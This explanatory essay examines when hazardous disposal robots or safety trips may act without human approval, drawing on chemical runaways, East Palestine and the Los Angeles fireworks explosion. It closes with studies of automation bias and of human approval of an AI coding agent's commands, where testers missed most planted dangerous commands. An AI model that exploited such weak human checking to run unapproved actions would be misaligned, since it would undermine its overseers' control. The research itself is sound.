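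The safety case must also remain open to correction long after the robot has packed the waste. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose attaching a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, to each claim in the argument. A claim would automatically reopen for review if evidence from operation lowered confidence below that level. They have not built this part yet. At Oldbury, the decisive evidence might arrive decades late, when someone opens a container for another reason and finds the wrong thing in it. By then the robot will have been scrapped and its suppliers may no longer exist, so the site's owner has to keep the measurements, the software version and the list of containers in a form that its successors can read.

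## Chemical emergencies: when waiting for a person adds danger

A chemical reaction that is heating itself may not leave time for a person to decide what to do, whereas radioactive waste in a sealed container can usually wait. Chemical plants therefore use automatic equipment that cools, dilutes or releases a reactor's contents without anyone's approval. The strongest argument against requiring a person to confirm every hazardous action is that, in some emergencies, waiting for approval causes the accident.

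### How a reaction runs away

Many reactions give off heat, and as a rule of thumb, a 10°C rise doubles the speed of a reaction. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a thermal runaway begins when a reaction generates heat faster than the surroundings carry it away. If a reactor at 100°C with cooling water at 20°C warms to 110°C, it produces about twice as much heat, but the cooling removes only about 12% more. During a runaway, the pressure of boiling liquid and gas can burst the vessel.

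Plants have several ways to interrupt this:

- Emergency cooling removes more heat through the reactor's jacket or coils.
- Quenching adds a liquid that cools and dilutes the chemicals.
- Dumping drops the contents into a separate tank, where they can mix with a quench liquid.
- An inhibitor is a substance that slows or stops the reaction.
- Venting releases pressure, and the escaping vapour takes heat with it.

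An automatic trip can start most of these. A sensor measures one quantity, such as temperature, and a simple circuit opens or closes a valve when the reading passes a fixed limit. HSE's *Control systems* recommends valves that move to the safe position if they lose power. It also recommends measuring a failure as directly as possible. A sensor that only checks whether the stirrer's shaft is turning can't detect that the blades have fallen off, so it is better to measure the turning force.

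The method has to suit the failure. For example, a quench liquid works only if it mixes with the chemicals, so HSE's *Quench Systems* describes its value as doubtful where a stopped stirrer could cause the runaway reaction.

### Ten minutes at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida, in a 2,450-gallon (9,300-litre) reactor. The first step combined molten sodium with other chemicals and gave off heat. On 19 December 2007, the operator probably started the cooling at about 360°F (182°C), as the procedure specified, but the temperature kept rising, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

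At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the two owners, who were off site, to report a cooling problem. One of them, a chemical engineer, came back and went to the control room, then to the reactor. He told a worker that he expected a fire, waved employees away, and returned to the control room, 50 feet (15 metres) from the reactor. At 1:33 pm the reactor burst and its contents exploded. Four people died, including the engineer and the operator, and 32 were injured, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

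The time for useful action was probably shorter than ten minutes. In laboratory tests, the CSB found a second, more violent reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, which began above 390°F (199°C). The pressure in a sealed test cell rose at up to 32,000 pounds per square inch (psi) a minute. At that rate, it would reach the 600 psi rating of T2's reactor in about one second.

The operator passed the problem to someone more senior, which is roughly what an escalation rule would require. The procedures in use contained no emergency instructions for a loss of cooling, although earlier versions had told operators to open the water valves fully. The site had a backup source of water, but the operator could not use it immediately.

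The CSB found that a single fault could disable T2's cooling system and that the pressure relief could not handle a runaway reaction. It did not find that an automatic trip would have saved T2. A trip that increased cooling would have relied on the same failed system, and quenching with water would have been disastrous because of the sodium.

The CSB did identify one automatic device that would probably have worked, a rupture disk set to a lower pressure. A rupture disk is a plate that bursts at a set pressure, without needing power, software or approval. Employees said the reactor's disk was set to 400 psi. At 75 psi, it would probably have burst during the first reaction and let the liquid boil off before the second could begin.

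Someone still had to choose the right setting. The owners were probably unaware of the second reaction, and the CSB named T2's failure to recognise the runaway hazard as the root cause. Three of the first ten batches had produced unexpected heat, and T2 had responded by changing the recipe and relying on its operators. The accident therefore supports both automatic protection during the emergency and much more careful human approval of the process beforehand.

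An explosion at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024 was similar. According to CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), a vent valve failed in the closed position and a sugar ingredient began to decompose faster. The emergency relief opened automatically, but it would have needed to be four times larger to relieve the pressure, which reached 237 psi in a vessel rated for 75 psi.

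The plant's procedures required staff to evacuate when pressure or temperature passed a safe limit. No alarm sounded when this happened, and poor training had left staff unsure of the danger. They kept troubleshooting, and two people died when the control room collapsed. An automatic siren might have saved them even though the pressure relief was too small, and a false alarm would have done little more than interrupt a batch.

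### How often people and trips fail

Engineers rate a safety function by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when something calls on it. The general standard IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511, group these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the bands are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accidents |
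|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The rating covers everything from the sensor to the valve, so a system with an excellent computer and a sticky valve does not qualify for a high level. HSE notes that valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part.

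People are less reliable than most of the entries in this table. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in 100 may be achievable. If a company claims that an alarm and an operator together reduce risk more than tenfold, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires it to manage them as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip.

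Even a failure rate of one in 10 assumes decent conditions. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026), a consultancy paper, lists these as a clear alarm, a practical action, enough time to take it, and a safe position afterwards. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) adds that the operator is almost always busy with other tasks when the alarm sounds. No single minimum time applies everywhere, but ten minutes is a common rule of thumb for someone already in the control room. T2 would only just have met it, counting from the phone call.

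Suppose a reactor starts to run away once in ten years, and bursts unless something stops it. If the only protection is an operator who fails 1 time in 10, there will be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century. If it is instead an automatic trip that fails 1 time in 200 (SIL 2), there will be 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years.

Now suppose a rule requires the operator's approval before the trip can act. The operator and the trip must then both work, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.995, or about 0.896. The protection fails about 10.4% of the time, so there will be about 0.0104 accidents a year. Requiring approval makes an accident about 21 times as likely as with the trip alone. Even with the best operator, who fails 1 time in 100, an accident would be about three times as likely.

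If the operator can instead act early but the trip doesn't require approval, an accident requires both the operator and the trip to fail. This happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. A person therefore helps as a second way to start the protection, but requiring their approval before it starts adds danger.

These figures, like those for the waste sorter's gate, assume that the two failures are independent, so the alarm and the trip need separate sensors. This kind of calculation is usually called layer of protection analysis. *LOPA*, a paper on the method, warns that it looks simple and can give a false sense of security. At T2, nobody could have included the second reaction in such a calculation without already knowing about it.

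### When the protection does harm

A spurious trip happens when the equipment acts although nothing is wrong. It may ruin a batch, and restarting the plant brings more risks. If it happens every week, staff will be tempted to bypass the trip. A common remedy is to fit three sensors and act only when at least two agree. One sensor that wrongly reads high can then no longer cause a trip by itself. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, two or more will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. This does little good if a technician has miscalibrated all three in the same way.

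An automatic safety system can injure people even when it activates correctly. In May 2018, a reactor was starting up after maintenance at a Kuraray plant in Pasadena, Texas, when high pressure activated its emergency relief system, which released flammable ethylene into an area where contractors were working (CSB, 2022). The vapour ignited, injuring 23 workers, and burned for about three minutes until the pressure fell and the relief valve closed. The release totalled 2,347 pounds (just over a tonne), according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

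A person asked to approve that release might have cleared the area first, if there was time. But the CSB's explanation was that the pipe did not discharge to a safe location, which engineers can correct years before an emergency. They can also keep nonessential workers away during a start-up. People need to approve where a vent leads when they design it, because they can do little about that once the vent opens.

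For toxic chemicals, the vent may need a tank or scrubber to catch the vapour. In 2004, a runaway reaction at MFG Chemical in Dalton, Georgia, released a cloud that sent 154 people to hospital. The CSB concluded that MFG could have avoided this by researching the reaction's hazards and designing the emergency vent to contain the vapour.

### Why a robot is not a trip

A trip can dump a whole reactor without approval, but that doesn't justify giving a robot the same freedom to neutralise one leaking drum. The main difference is that the trip, like the robots at Pueblo, doesn't have to identify anything. Engineers already know the reactor's contents and have chosen the response, so the trip only has to detect whether one reading has passed a limit. A robot facing an unlabelled drum has to work out what the material is and which treatment suits it, and it can't determine either from an accurate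 temperature reading alone.

A failure rate also means something different for a robot than for a trip. The trip in the example fails once in 200 demands, but a demand comes only once in ten years. A robot that identifies 1,000 drums a year and gets one in 200 wrong will make five mistakes a year. Many of them may be harmless, but equal failure rates don't show that the robot and the trip are equally safe.

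A robot is also harder to test than an automatic valve. A technician can heat the valve's temperature sensor and check that the valve opens, but no equivalent test covers every chemical, container and mixture that a robot may find on an abandoned site. HSE says plants should treat a learning system that directly controls a process as novel and assess its risks accordingly. That guidance predates today's AI, but such systems are still hard to test.

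A robot can still carry automatic shutoffs that, like the nuclear robot's safety monitor, are separate from its recognition software. For example, a circuit with its own gas meter can switch off the cutting tool when flammable vapour approaches an explosive concentration.

### Containing a hazard and disposing of it

Most of a plant's automatic responses stop a situation from getting worse and leave the disposal for later. HSE points out that quenching may spoil the batch for good, but the plant still has to plan how to dispose of the resulting liquid. The distinction between stopping a situation from getting worse and disposing of the material can also help to decide what a robot may do without a person's approval.

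| Act | What people can still decide | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Close a valve or cover a drain | How to treat all the material | Pressure or liquid builds up behind the barrier |
| Quench, or dump into a closed tank | How to dispose of the mixture | The liquid reacts with the contents, or the tank is too small |
| Vent to the open air | What to do with the remainder | Fire or poisoning outside the vessel |
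| Neutralise, burn or detonate | Only how to deal with the residue | The robot has misidentified the material |

Closing a valve and quenching contain the hazard, while the actions in the last row dispose of it. Venting partly contains the hazard and partly disposes of it, because the vapour that escapes cannot be recovered. Venting should be automatic where engineers have designed the vent for a known reaction and given it a safe outlet. A mobile robot that punctures a swollen drum has neither a vent designed for the reaction inside nor a safe outlet for the vapour.

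Containment and waiting can both be dangerous. Some materials decompose slowly in storage and warm up until they explode, according to HSE, and a powder drier can hold enough heat after shutdown for residues to start decomposing. An overpack is a good hold state for a leaking drum but could be a bad one for a self-heating drum, because the extra layer slows heat loss. Fear of a self-heating reaction also led to the decision to burn vinyl chloride at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023.

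Suppose a robot finds an unidentified drum in the shade whose surface has warmed from 30°C to 36°C in an hour. The robot shouldn't seal the drum in an overpack or spray it with water, which might react with the contents. It can sound an alarm, back away and keep a thermal camera on the drum without knowing what is inside. Its request for help should include a deadline. If specialists consider 60°C the point at which everyone must leave, they have at most four hours at the present rate, and less if the heating speeds up.

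The hardest case is a drum that may explode within minutes beside someone who can't leave. If staff know the contents and have tested a neutralising agent, they can approve in advance that the robot adds it automatically when the drum reaches a set temperature. If the contents are unknown, adding a chemical could make the drum explode sooner, so the robot would do better to help the person get out or put a barrier between them and the drum.

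### Cleaning up a contaminated shop

In April 2026 Dstl reported on a trial in which robots searched an empty shopping unit for contamination, took samples and cleaned it. The environment department, Defra, funded the work to prepare for chemical, biological and radiological incidents. One drone carried both a swab and a decontamination spray. Createc, one of the companies behind the Oldbury waste sorter, supplied control software for another drone, a robot dog and four-wheeled vehicles. These vehicles are autonomous, but an operator can switch them to remote control.

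The switch lets a person take over, but that does not mean a person has to approve the spraying. Dstl did not say who decides when to spray. If the vehicle sprays unless someone intervenes, this is veto supervision, which depends on a working link, as with the sea-mine neutralisers.

Spraying counts as disposal because it is meant to destroy or remove the contamination. It may also spoil the evidence of what the substance was, so the robot should take the swab first, and a person should normally see the result before approving the spray. In an empty shop with the doors shut, that delay adds little danger. The situation is more urgent if vapour is drifting through the ventilation into an occupied shop next door, but the robot could shut off the fans and sound an alarm. Shutting off the fans would let the vapour build up inside the unit, so the people who approve this response in advance would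 need to be sure that nobody is left there.

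## Two disposals that people approved: East Palestine and Los Angeles

A person's approval is worth little if it is based on poor information. In Los Angeles in 2021, a police bomb squad set off homemade fireworks in a steel vessel that was too weak to contain them. In East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, an incident commander let contractors burn the contents of five railway tank cars, and investigators later found the burn was unnecessary. No autonomous machine took part in either decision. In both cases, someone at the scene had already told colleagues or contractors that the plan was wrong.

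### Burning five tank cars in Ohio

A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine on the night of 3 February 2023 after a wheel bearing overheated, and several cars caught fire. Five of the derailed tank cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that railways carry as a liquid under pressure and factories turn into PVC plastic. Its molecules can join into long chains in a reaction called polymerisation, which gives off heat. In a closed tank car, that heat could speed up the reaction, as it did at T2 Laboratories, until the tank burst.

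The railway's contractors believed that polymerisation had started and advised a "vent and burn", in which explosive charges cut holes in the cars so that the liquid runs into a pit and burns. Railways are supposed to use this only as a last resort. The decision belonged to the incident commander, the local fire chief Keith Drabick, who later testified that he had 13 minutes to make it. He agreed, and on 6 February the contractors blew open all five cars.

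The temperature readings did not support the contractors' theory. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car of most concern peaked at about 138°F (59°C) on 5 February and cooled to about 126°F (52°C) before the burn. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress in 2024 that polymerisation would have needed a rapid rise in temperature and a source of oxygen, and that there had been neither.

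The vinyl chloride came from OxyVinyls, whose experts testified that they were certain the feared reaction wasn't happening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024). Homendy said that OxyVinyls people at the scene told the contractors this before the burn, but that the incident commander didn't know they were there.

The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) blames the commander's decision to approve the burn on "incomplete and misleading information" from Norfolk Southern officials and contractors. It also finds that the burn was not necessary to prevent a tank car from failing.

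The mistake about the temperature lasted for weeks. In its preliminary report later that February, the board still said that the temperature in one car had been rising. Anyone who had seen the readings in order, with their times, could have corrected this at once.

### Was the commander wrong to agree?

The governor of Ohio, the first responders and the hazardous-materials experts who made the decision have defended it. According to the Los Angeles Times, they say an explosion was probably imminent based on what they knew that day, so burning was the best option despite the risk of releasing cancer-causing dioxins. Norfolk Southern has said that it received conflicting advice from OxyVinyls.

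This is a fair defence of the commander, but a weaker one of the people who advised him. If an explosion would do 20 times as much harm as a controlled burn, the burn is the better choice whenever the chance of an explosion is above 5%. If the contractors put that chance at 80% and the commander has heard from nobody else, he should choose the burn.

Hearing the manufacturer's view might not have changed the commander's mind by itself. If OxyVinyls had put the chance near zero and he had trusted both sides equally, his estimate would have been about 40%, still far above 5%. (All these figures are invented.) But he would have known that the experts disagreed, and could have asked what evidence would settle the matter. A few more hours of temperature readings would have been an obvious answer, because a runaway reaction heats up and a car recovering from a fire cools down.

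It was hard to ask that question in 13 minutes. The commander needed to know whether his deadline came from the material, as when a drum is heating toward a known danger point, or from something people could change, such as a plan to finish before dark or a crew's schedule.

### What a robot could have added at East Palestine

A simple robot beside the tank cars, with no recognition software, could have measured their temperature every ten minutes and sent a graph to everyone in the command post. A reading of 126°F means little to a fire chief who doesn't know whether the previous one was 110°F or 138°F. The graph would also have shown any gaps in the readings, so people could have seen whether a claim that the temperature was "still rising" relied on a reading from the day before.

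The robot could have treated the manufacturer's opinion as a required part of its request for approval. US shipping papers for hazardous materials list an emergency telephone number, so the software could have called it and passed the answer to the commander in the manufacturer's own words.

It could not have shown him whom to believe. A thermometer on the outside of a tank measures the temperature of the steel near it, and the liquid may be hotter elsewhere. Deciding whether the cooling ruled out polymerisation required knowledge of the chemistry. The manufacturer might also have had reasons to play down the danger of its product.

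The robot also should not have had the power to forbid the burn. A rule such as "no burning unless the temperature is rising" would have given the right result at East Palestine, but with a badly placed sensor it could have prevented an urgently needed burn. Refusing is a safe default only if waiting is safe, and the experts disagreed about whether it was.

### The fireworks on East 27th Street

On 30 June 2021, Los Angeles police found about 32,000 pounds (14.5 tonnes) of illegal fireworks at a house on a residential street. Most were factory-made, and officers spent the day loading them onto trucks. The bomb squad also found 280 small homemade devices and just over 40 larger ones the size of soda cans. Many were leaking silvery powder, and the squad judged some too dangerous to transport through a crowded area, according to the ATF, the federal agency that investigates explosions.

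The squad decided to set the devices off together in a total containment vessel, a truck-mounted steel sphere that contains a blast and lets the gas out slowly. The technicians would add an explosive called a counter charge to set off the devices. They had to make sure the devices and the counter charge combined stayed within the vessel's limit.

Bomb technicians state such limits in net explosive weight, which is the weight of TNT with the same power. Each pound of flash powder, the explosive in the fireworks, counts as about 0.8 pounds of TNT, and each pound of the sheet explosive in the counter charge as about 1.27. The squad's estimates and the ATF's later figures appear in the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Inquiry Regarding the 27th Street Explosion* (2022):

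| Quantity | Squad's estimate | ATF's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Powder in each small device | 0.5 oz | 1.3 oz |
| Powder in each large device | 1.5 oz | 4.94 oz |
| All devices, as TNT | About 10 lb | 28.08 lb |
| Counter charge, as TNT | 6.5 lb | 11.77 lb |
| Total, as TNT | 16.5 lb (7.5 kg) | 39.85 lb (18.1 kg) |

The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD significantly underestimated weight of fireworks before detonating explosion that injured 17* (2021) gives an early federal figure of about 42 pounds, which is still widely quoted. The final figure of 39.85 pounds is a minimum, because it leaves out several other kinds of firework in the vessel. The ATF did not know how much explosive they contained.

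The manufacturer rated the vessel for repeated blasts of 15 pounds of C-4, a military explosive, equivalent to 19.2 pounds of TNT. Its rating for a single blast, after which the vessel might need repair, was based on a computer simulation and was 26 pounds of C-4, or about 33.3 pounds of TNT. The squad's load was about twice the limit for repeated blasts and 20% above the limit for a single blast.

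The technicians believed that the vessel's limit was 40 pounds. The ATF thought this figure might have come from a specification sheet, which mentions a test with 40 pounds of C-4. The manufacturer ran that test to make the vessel fail.

### Judging weight by hand

The technician who estimated the weight of the fireworks held the devices, checked an X-ray to see how full they were, and guessed. He believed his guess was high. According to ATF's *716 E. 27th Street Explosion*, he told investigators that nobody had weighed the material for disposal on a scale.

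Weighing a sample would have been easy. The squad had already cut open one device of each type by remote control to collect evidence for a prosecution, and the powder had fallen into a box. The squad's truck carried a scale and a weight for calibrating it. The Los Angeles Times reported that Michel Moore, the chief of police, suggested the technicians may have skipped weighing to handle the devices less. Limiting handling would be a good reason with an unfamiliar bomb, but the technician had already picked these devices up to judge their weight.

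A logistics officer did use the scale to weigh the sheet explosive for the counter charge, and got 9 pounds, equivalent to about 11.5 pounds of TNT. The supervisor kept using the technician's estimate of 6.5. If he had added 11.5 pounds to the 10 estimated for the fireworks, he would have got 21.5 pounds, above the vessel's routine limit. That could have stopped the operation even though the estimate for the fireworks was badly wrong.

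The same officer later told the ATF that the vessel's limits were 15 pounds of C-4 for routine use and 25 for a single emergency blast. If he knew this on the day, he had both the right limit and part of the right weight at the scene, but the plan didn't need his approval.

### The warning

The most experienced technician there had spent 18 years in the bomb squad. He told his colleagues several times that the load was too big for one blast and that they should split it up. By his account, they replied that they had done the calculations. When he lifted a corner of the box and told the supervisor that it was too heavy, the supervisor told him to relax.

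The supervisor remembered a vague concern. He told the technicians to "hash it out" and walked away, because he thought officers might not speak freely in front of him. He said nobody came back to him with an objection.

According to *LAPD Bomb Squad Miscalculated Fireworks in Massive Blast*, another squad member argued that the total amount looked big but the net explosive weight did not. The two can differ because a box of fireworks contains a lot of cardboard. But nobody had measured the net weight either, so the calculation was a guess and could not refute the warning. The unexpectedly heavy box was evidence against that guess.

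The same technician also objected that reporters and onlookers were too close, and this time the supervisor paused the operation and moved people back about a block on each side. Nobody had a calculation that appeared to show that people were safe where they stood. The episode is also good evidence for keeping people involved, because a scale could not have detected that the onlookers were too close.

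At 7:37 pm the supervisor pressed the button and the vessel burst. Its door, which weighed about 525 pounds (238 kg), flew about 1,300 feet (400 metres) and damaged the roof of a house. Press reports said 17 people were injured, but the Office of the Inspector General lists 16, of whom ten were police and federal staff and six were civilians. The blast displaced 75 people and damaged 37 vehicles and dozens of homes. Streetsblog LA's *Anatomy of an Officer-Involved Explosion* (2021) says it also contributed to the deaths of two elderly residents, but the official inquiry lists no deaths.

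The next day a police lieutenant said that the squad had loaded 10 pounds and followed all protocols, according to ABC7's *South LA fireworks explosion occurred after 'catastrophic failure' during planned detonation*. The weight was wrong, but the squad had no rule about weighing, so it hadn't broken one. It had always estimated by eye, and this had worked in nearly 40 earlier detonations because the loads were small. Those detonations were poor evidence that estimating was safe for a large load, and a robot's record with small loads would be poor evidence too.

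### A scale and a locked firing circuit

A robot that loaded the vessel could have weighed the box first, and a lock could have kept the firing circuit disconnected while the total weight was above the limit. The lock belongs on the vessel rather than on the robot's arm, because a crew in a hurry could load the box by hand. The lock would use the same principle as the separate firing circuit on a bomb-disposal robot. The vessel already had a light that turned green when its door closed, so a check on the load would not have been a large addition.

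Weighing the box would not have been enough by itself. If the crew had set the lock to 40 pounds, which they believed was the limit, the machine would have correctly measured 39.85 pounds and allowed the blast. The limit has to come from the manufacturer, in the right unit, and the crew should not be able to change it at the scene. Somebody also has to check the manufacturer's documents, because the vessel's manual in one place gives its capacity as 3 pounds of C-4, apparently a typing error for 15.

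Weighing a device also doesn't show how much of it is explosive rather than cardboard, or which explosive it contains. The cautious rule is to count the whole weight of each device as explosive until someone has opened and weighed a sample. This would sometimes reject a safe load and require an extra blast. But a mistake about the type of explosive could lead to an unsafe load being accepted. The ATF calculated that the devices held about 35 pounds of powder, equivalent to 28 pounds of TNT. The same weight of an explosive as strong as C-4 would be equivalent to about 45 pounds.

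A refusal is more useful if it comes with an alternative, which here could have been to split the load. If the counter charge shrank in proportion, two equal loads would each have equalled 19.9 pounds of TNT, just over the routine limit. Three would each have equalled about 13.3 pounds, leaving some room for the fireworks that the ATF could not count. The logistics officer said the vessel could take another full-sized blast within 15 minutes, so three blasts might have taken an hour or two longer, including the loading. The devices had already been waiting since the morning.

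The squad could always split the load, so there was no good reason to let anyone override the limit. This is the main difference from East Palestine, where people could not avoid the danger by doing the same job in smaller steps. A machine can reasonably refuse a human command when people still have another safe way to do the job. When refusing might cause a disaster, the machine should show people its readings, state its objection, and leave the decision to them.

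Even with a scale, the squad would still have had to ask whether to detonate on that street at all. According to the manual, the vessel was also designed to carry bombs away from populated areas, but the Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that anyone discussed moving the devices. The squad had no disposal range to take them to and was in the habit of detonating on the spot. Streetsblog LA asks why the police chose to do this in one of the most overcrowded neighbourhoods in the country. A robot could have listed moving the devices as an option, but the city would have had to provide a place to take them.

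The robot would have had similar trouble with the evacuation. Residents of the houses on either side of the fireworks declined to leave, and the officers let them stay. The police also kept no full record of who had left. The robot could have blocked the detonation until someone entered the number of people still indoors, but it could not have persuaded them to go, and it would have had to rely on whatever number was entered.

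### What the police changed

In its *Update On Explosion Involving Illegal Fireworks on 27th Street* (2021), the Los Angeles Police Department blamed the explosion on human error and the visual estimate. Moore said the squad would have to weigh explosives before detonating them and would no longer use a containment vessel for fireworks in residential areas, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Miscalculation' resulted in South LA fireworks explosion*. Technicians must also write down their calculations for a supervisor to check and approve.

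This adds a human approval after an accident in which people had already approved the plan, but it should help because the supervisor now gets written figures. The Office of the Inspector General recommended further changes, including scales in every technician's truck, a way for technicians to voice dissent, and a review of fatigue. The technicians had been working since the morning, some since five or six o'clock, and had moved tonnes of fireworks before one of them judged weights by hand. A machine has a clear advantage at weighing because tiredness does not affect a scale.

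### What an approval request should contain

A robot that asks for approval should give the approver the information that was missing in Ohio and Los Angeles. There are six things to include:

| Part of the request | Los Angeles | East Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| Measured facts | The weight of the load, beside the vessel's limit | Every temperature reading, with its time |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has weighed the fireworks | The liquid may be hotter than the outside of the tank |
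| Dissenting advice | The most experienced technician wants to split the load | The manufacturer's experts see no runaway reaction |
| Alternatives | Three smaller blasts, or moving the devices | Letting the cars cool and continuing to measure |
| Cost of waiting | Leaking devices stay on the street for another hour or two | Perhaps an explosion if the contractors are right, and little if the manufacturer is |
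| Who is exposed | The crew, onlookers and the neighbours who stayed | People near the cars, and people in the path of the smoke |

The request should label each figure as measured, estimated or copied from a document. "16.5 pounds" looks like a reading from a scale, but it was the sum of two guesses. The request should also state how large an error would change the decision. The squad's estimate was 2.7 pounds below the vessel's routine limit, so the blast would exceed that limit if the true weight was more than 16% above the estimate. Few technicians would claim that accuracy for weights judged by hand, and stating the 16% in the request would have made the problem obvious.

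Dissent has to reach the approver without passing through the people who made the proposal. At East Palestine, the contractors who advised the burn knew that the manufacturer disagreed. In Los Angeles, the objection went to the supervisor, who sent it back to the group that had rejected it. A robot's control panel could let anyone on the team attach an objection, and the firing circuit could stay disconnected until the approver had answered it. A stubborn colleague could cause some delay, but the approver can overrule an objection in one sentence, which also records the reason.

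A robot that proposes a disposal and also chooses the evidence for it is in much the same position as those contractors. Some of the evidence should therefore bypass the software that made the proposal. The scale or thermometer can send its readings directly to the approver's screen, and a camera can send a picture of the whole scene as well as the close-up that the software selected. If two instruments give different readings, the approver should see both rather than an average.

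The six parts also have to be short enough to read. A technician with 40 items a day will not study a page of figures for each, and a neat form may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. The request could put anything unusual at the top. The 9-pound counter charge on East 27th Street would have stood out, because most of those in the squad's log of earlier detonations weighed less than 5 pounds and the heaviest weighed 9.5.

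The request also needs to go to someone who can judge it. A small-town fire chief may have full authority over a derailment without knowing how vinyl chloride polymerises, so his screen should list a specialist he can call. The Los Angeles supervisor had the training but had left the planning to others. Having the robot record the approver's name would not solve either problem.

Finally, the approver should have more options than "yes" and "no". Someone who only suspects a problem may feel that refusing is too drastic, especially with a crew waiting and a street closed. A third option, "measure again", would let the approver act on the suspicion without rejecting the plan. In Los Angeles, measuring again would have meant using the scale already on the truck.

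## Experiments on people who check a machine's proposals

The approvers in East Palestine and Los Angeles had poor information, but better information would not have guaranteed a better check, because automation bias leads people to make two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an operator might overlook a bulging drum. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite better evidence. For example, an operator might approve burning a drum that the robot identified as solvent, even though the camera picture shows a pesticide label.

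The experiments on these errors used flight simulators, aircraft pictures and software assistants. They are good evidence that people check machines badly under some conditions, but they can't show how often a bomb technician or waste-plant operator would miss a robot's mistake.

### Students with an imperfect assistant

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated assistant that announced these events and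 told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the assistant sometimes made mistakes, but that the gauges and map never did.

Of 100 events, the assistant failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions about another six. Students with the assistant missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the assistant also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map in front of them contradicted each one.

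They overestimated how often the assistant was wrong, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Telling operators that a robot makes mistakes is therefore not enough to make them check it.

The group with the assistant still scored better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. It gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the assistant handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. At those rates, the assistant would no longer raise the total score if it got more than about a fifth of events wrong. But all mistakes count equally in that total, and in disposal one of the six lost responses could matter more than all of the 11 gained.

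### When people answer first

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After answering, most received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct.

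Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an operator more likely to defer to it. But these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the advice's influence, not the harm it did.

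*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports on the same test given to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025, and compares them with 702 young, university-educated participants from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey participants in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the AI was right in many of the trials. The paper's statistical model estimates that about 8% of cadets and 18% of the survey participants followed the AI when it was wrong.

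The academy's training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it, because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The rejection figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 trials. That is close to the study's count of 1,592, so the count apparently includes trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

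### Approving an AI agent's commands

The largest recent measurements come from software. Claude Code, an AI agent made by the company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it has traditionally asked permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

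To find out whether people were really checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used this result to justify making automatic checking the default in its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and much less than someone standing near a bomb. Low stakes don't explain why they got worse during a session, since the stakes were equally low at the beginning. Repetition probably explains the decline, although people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

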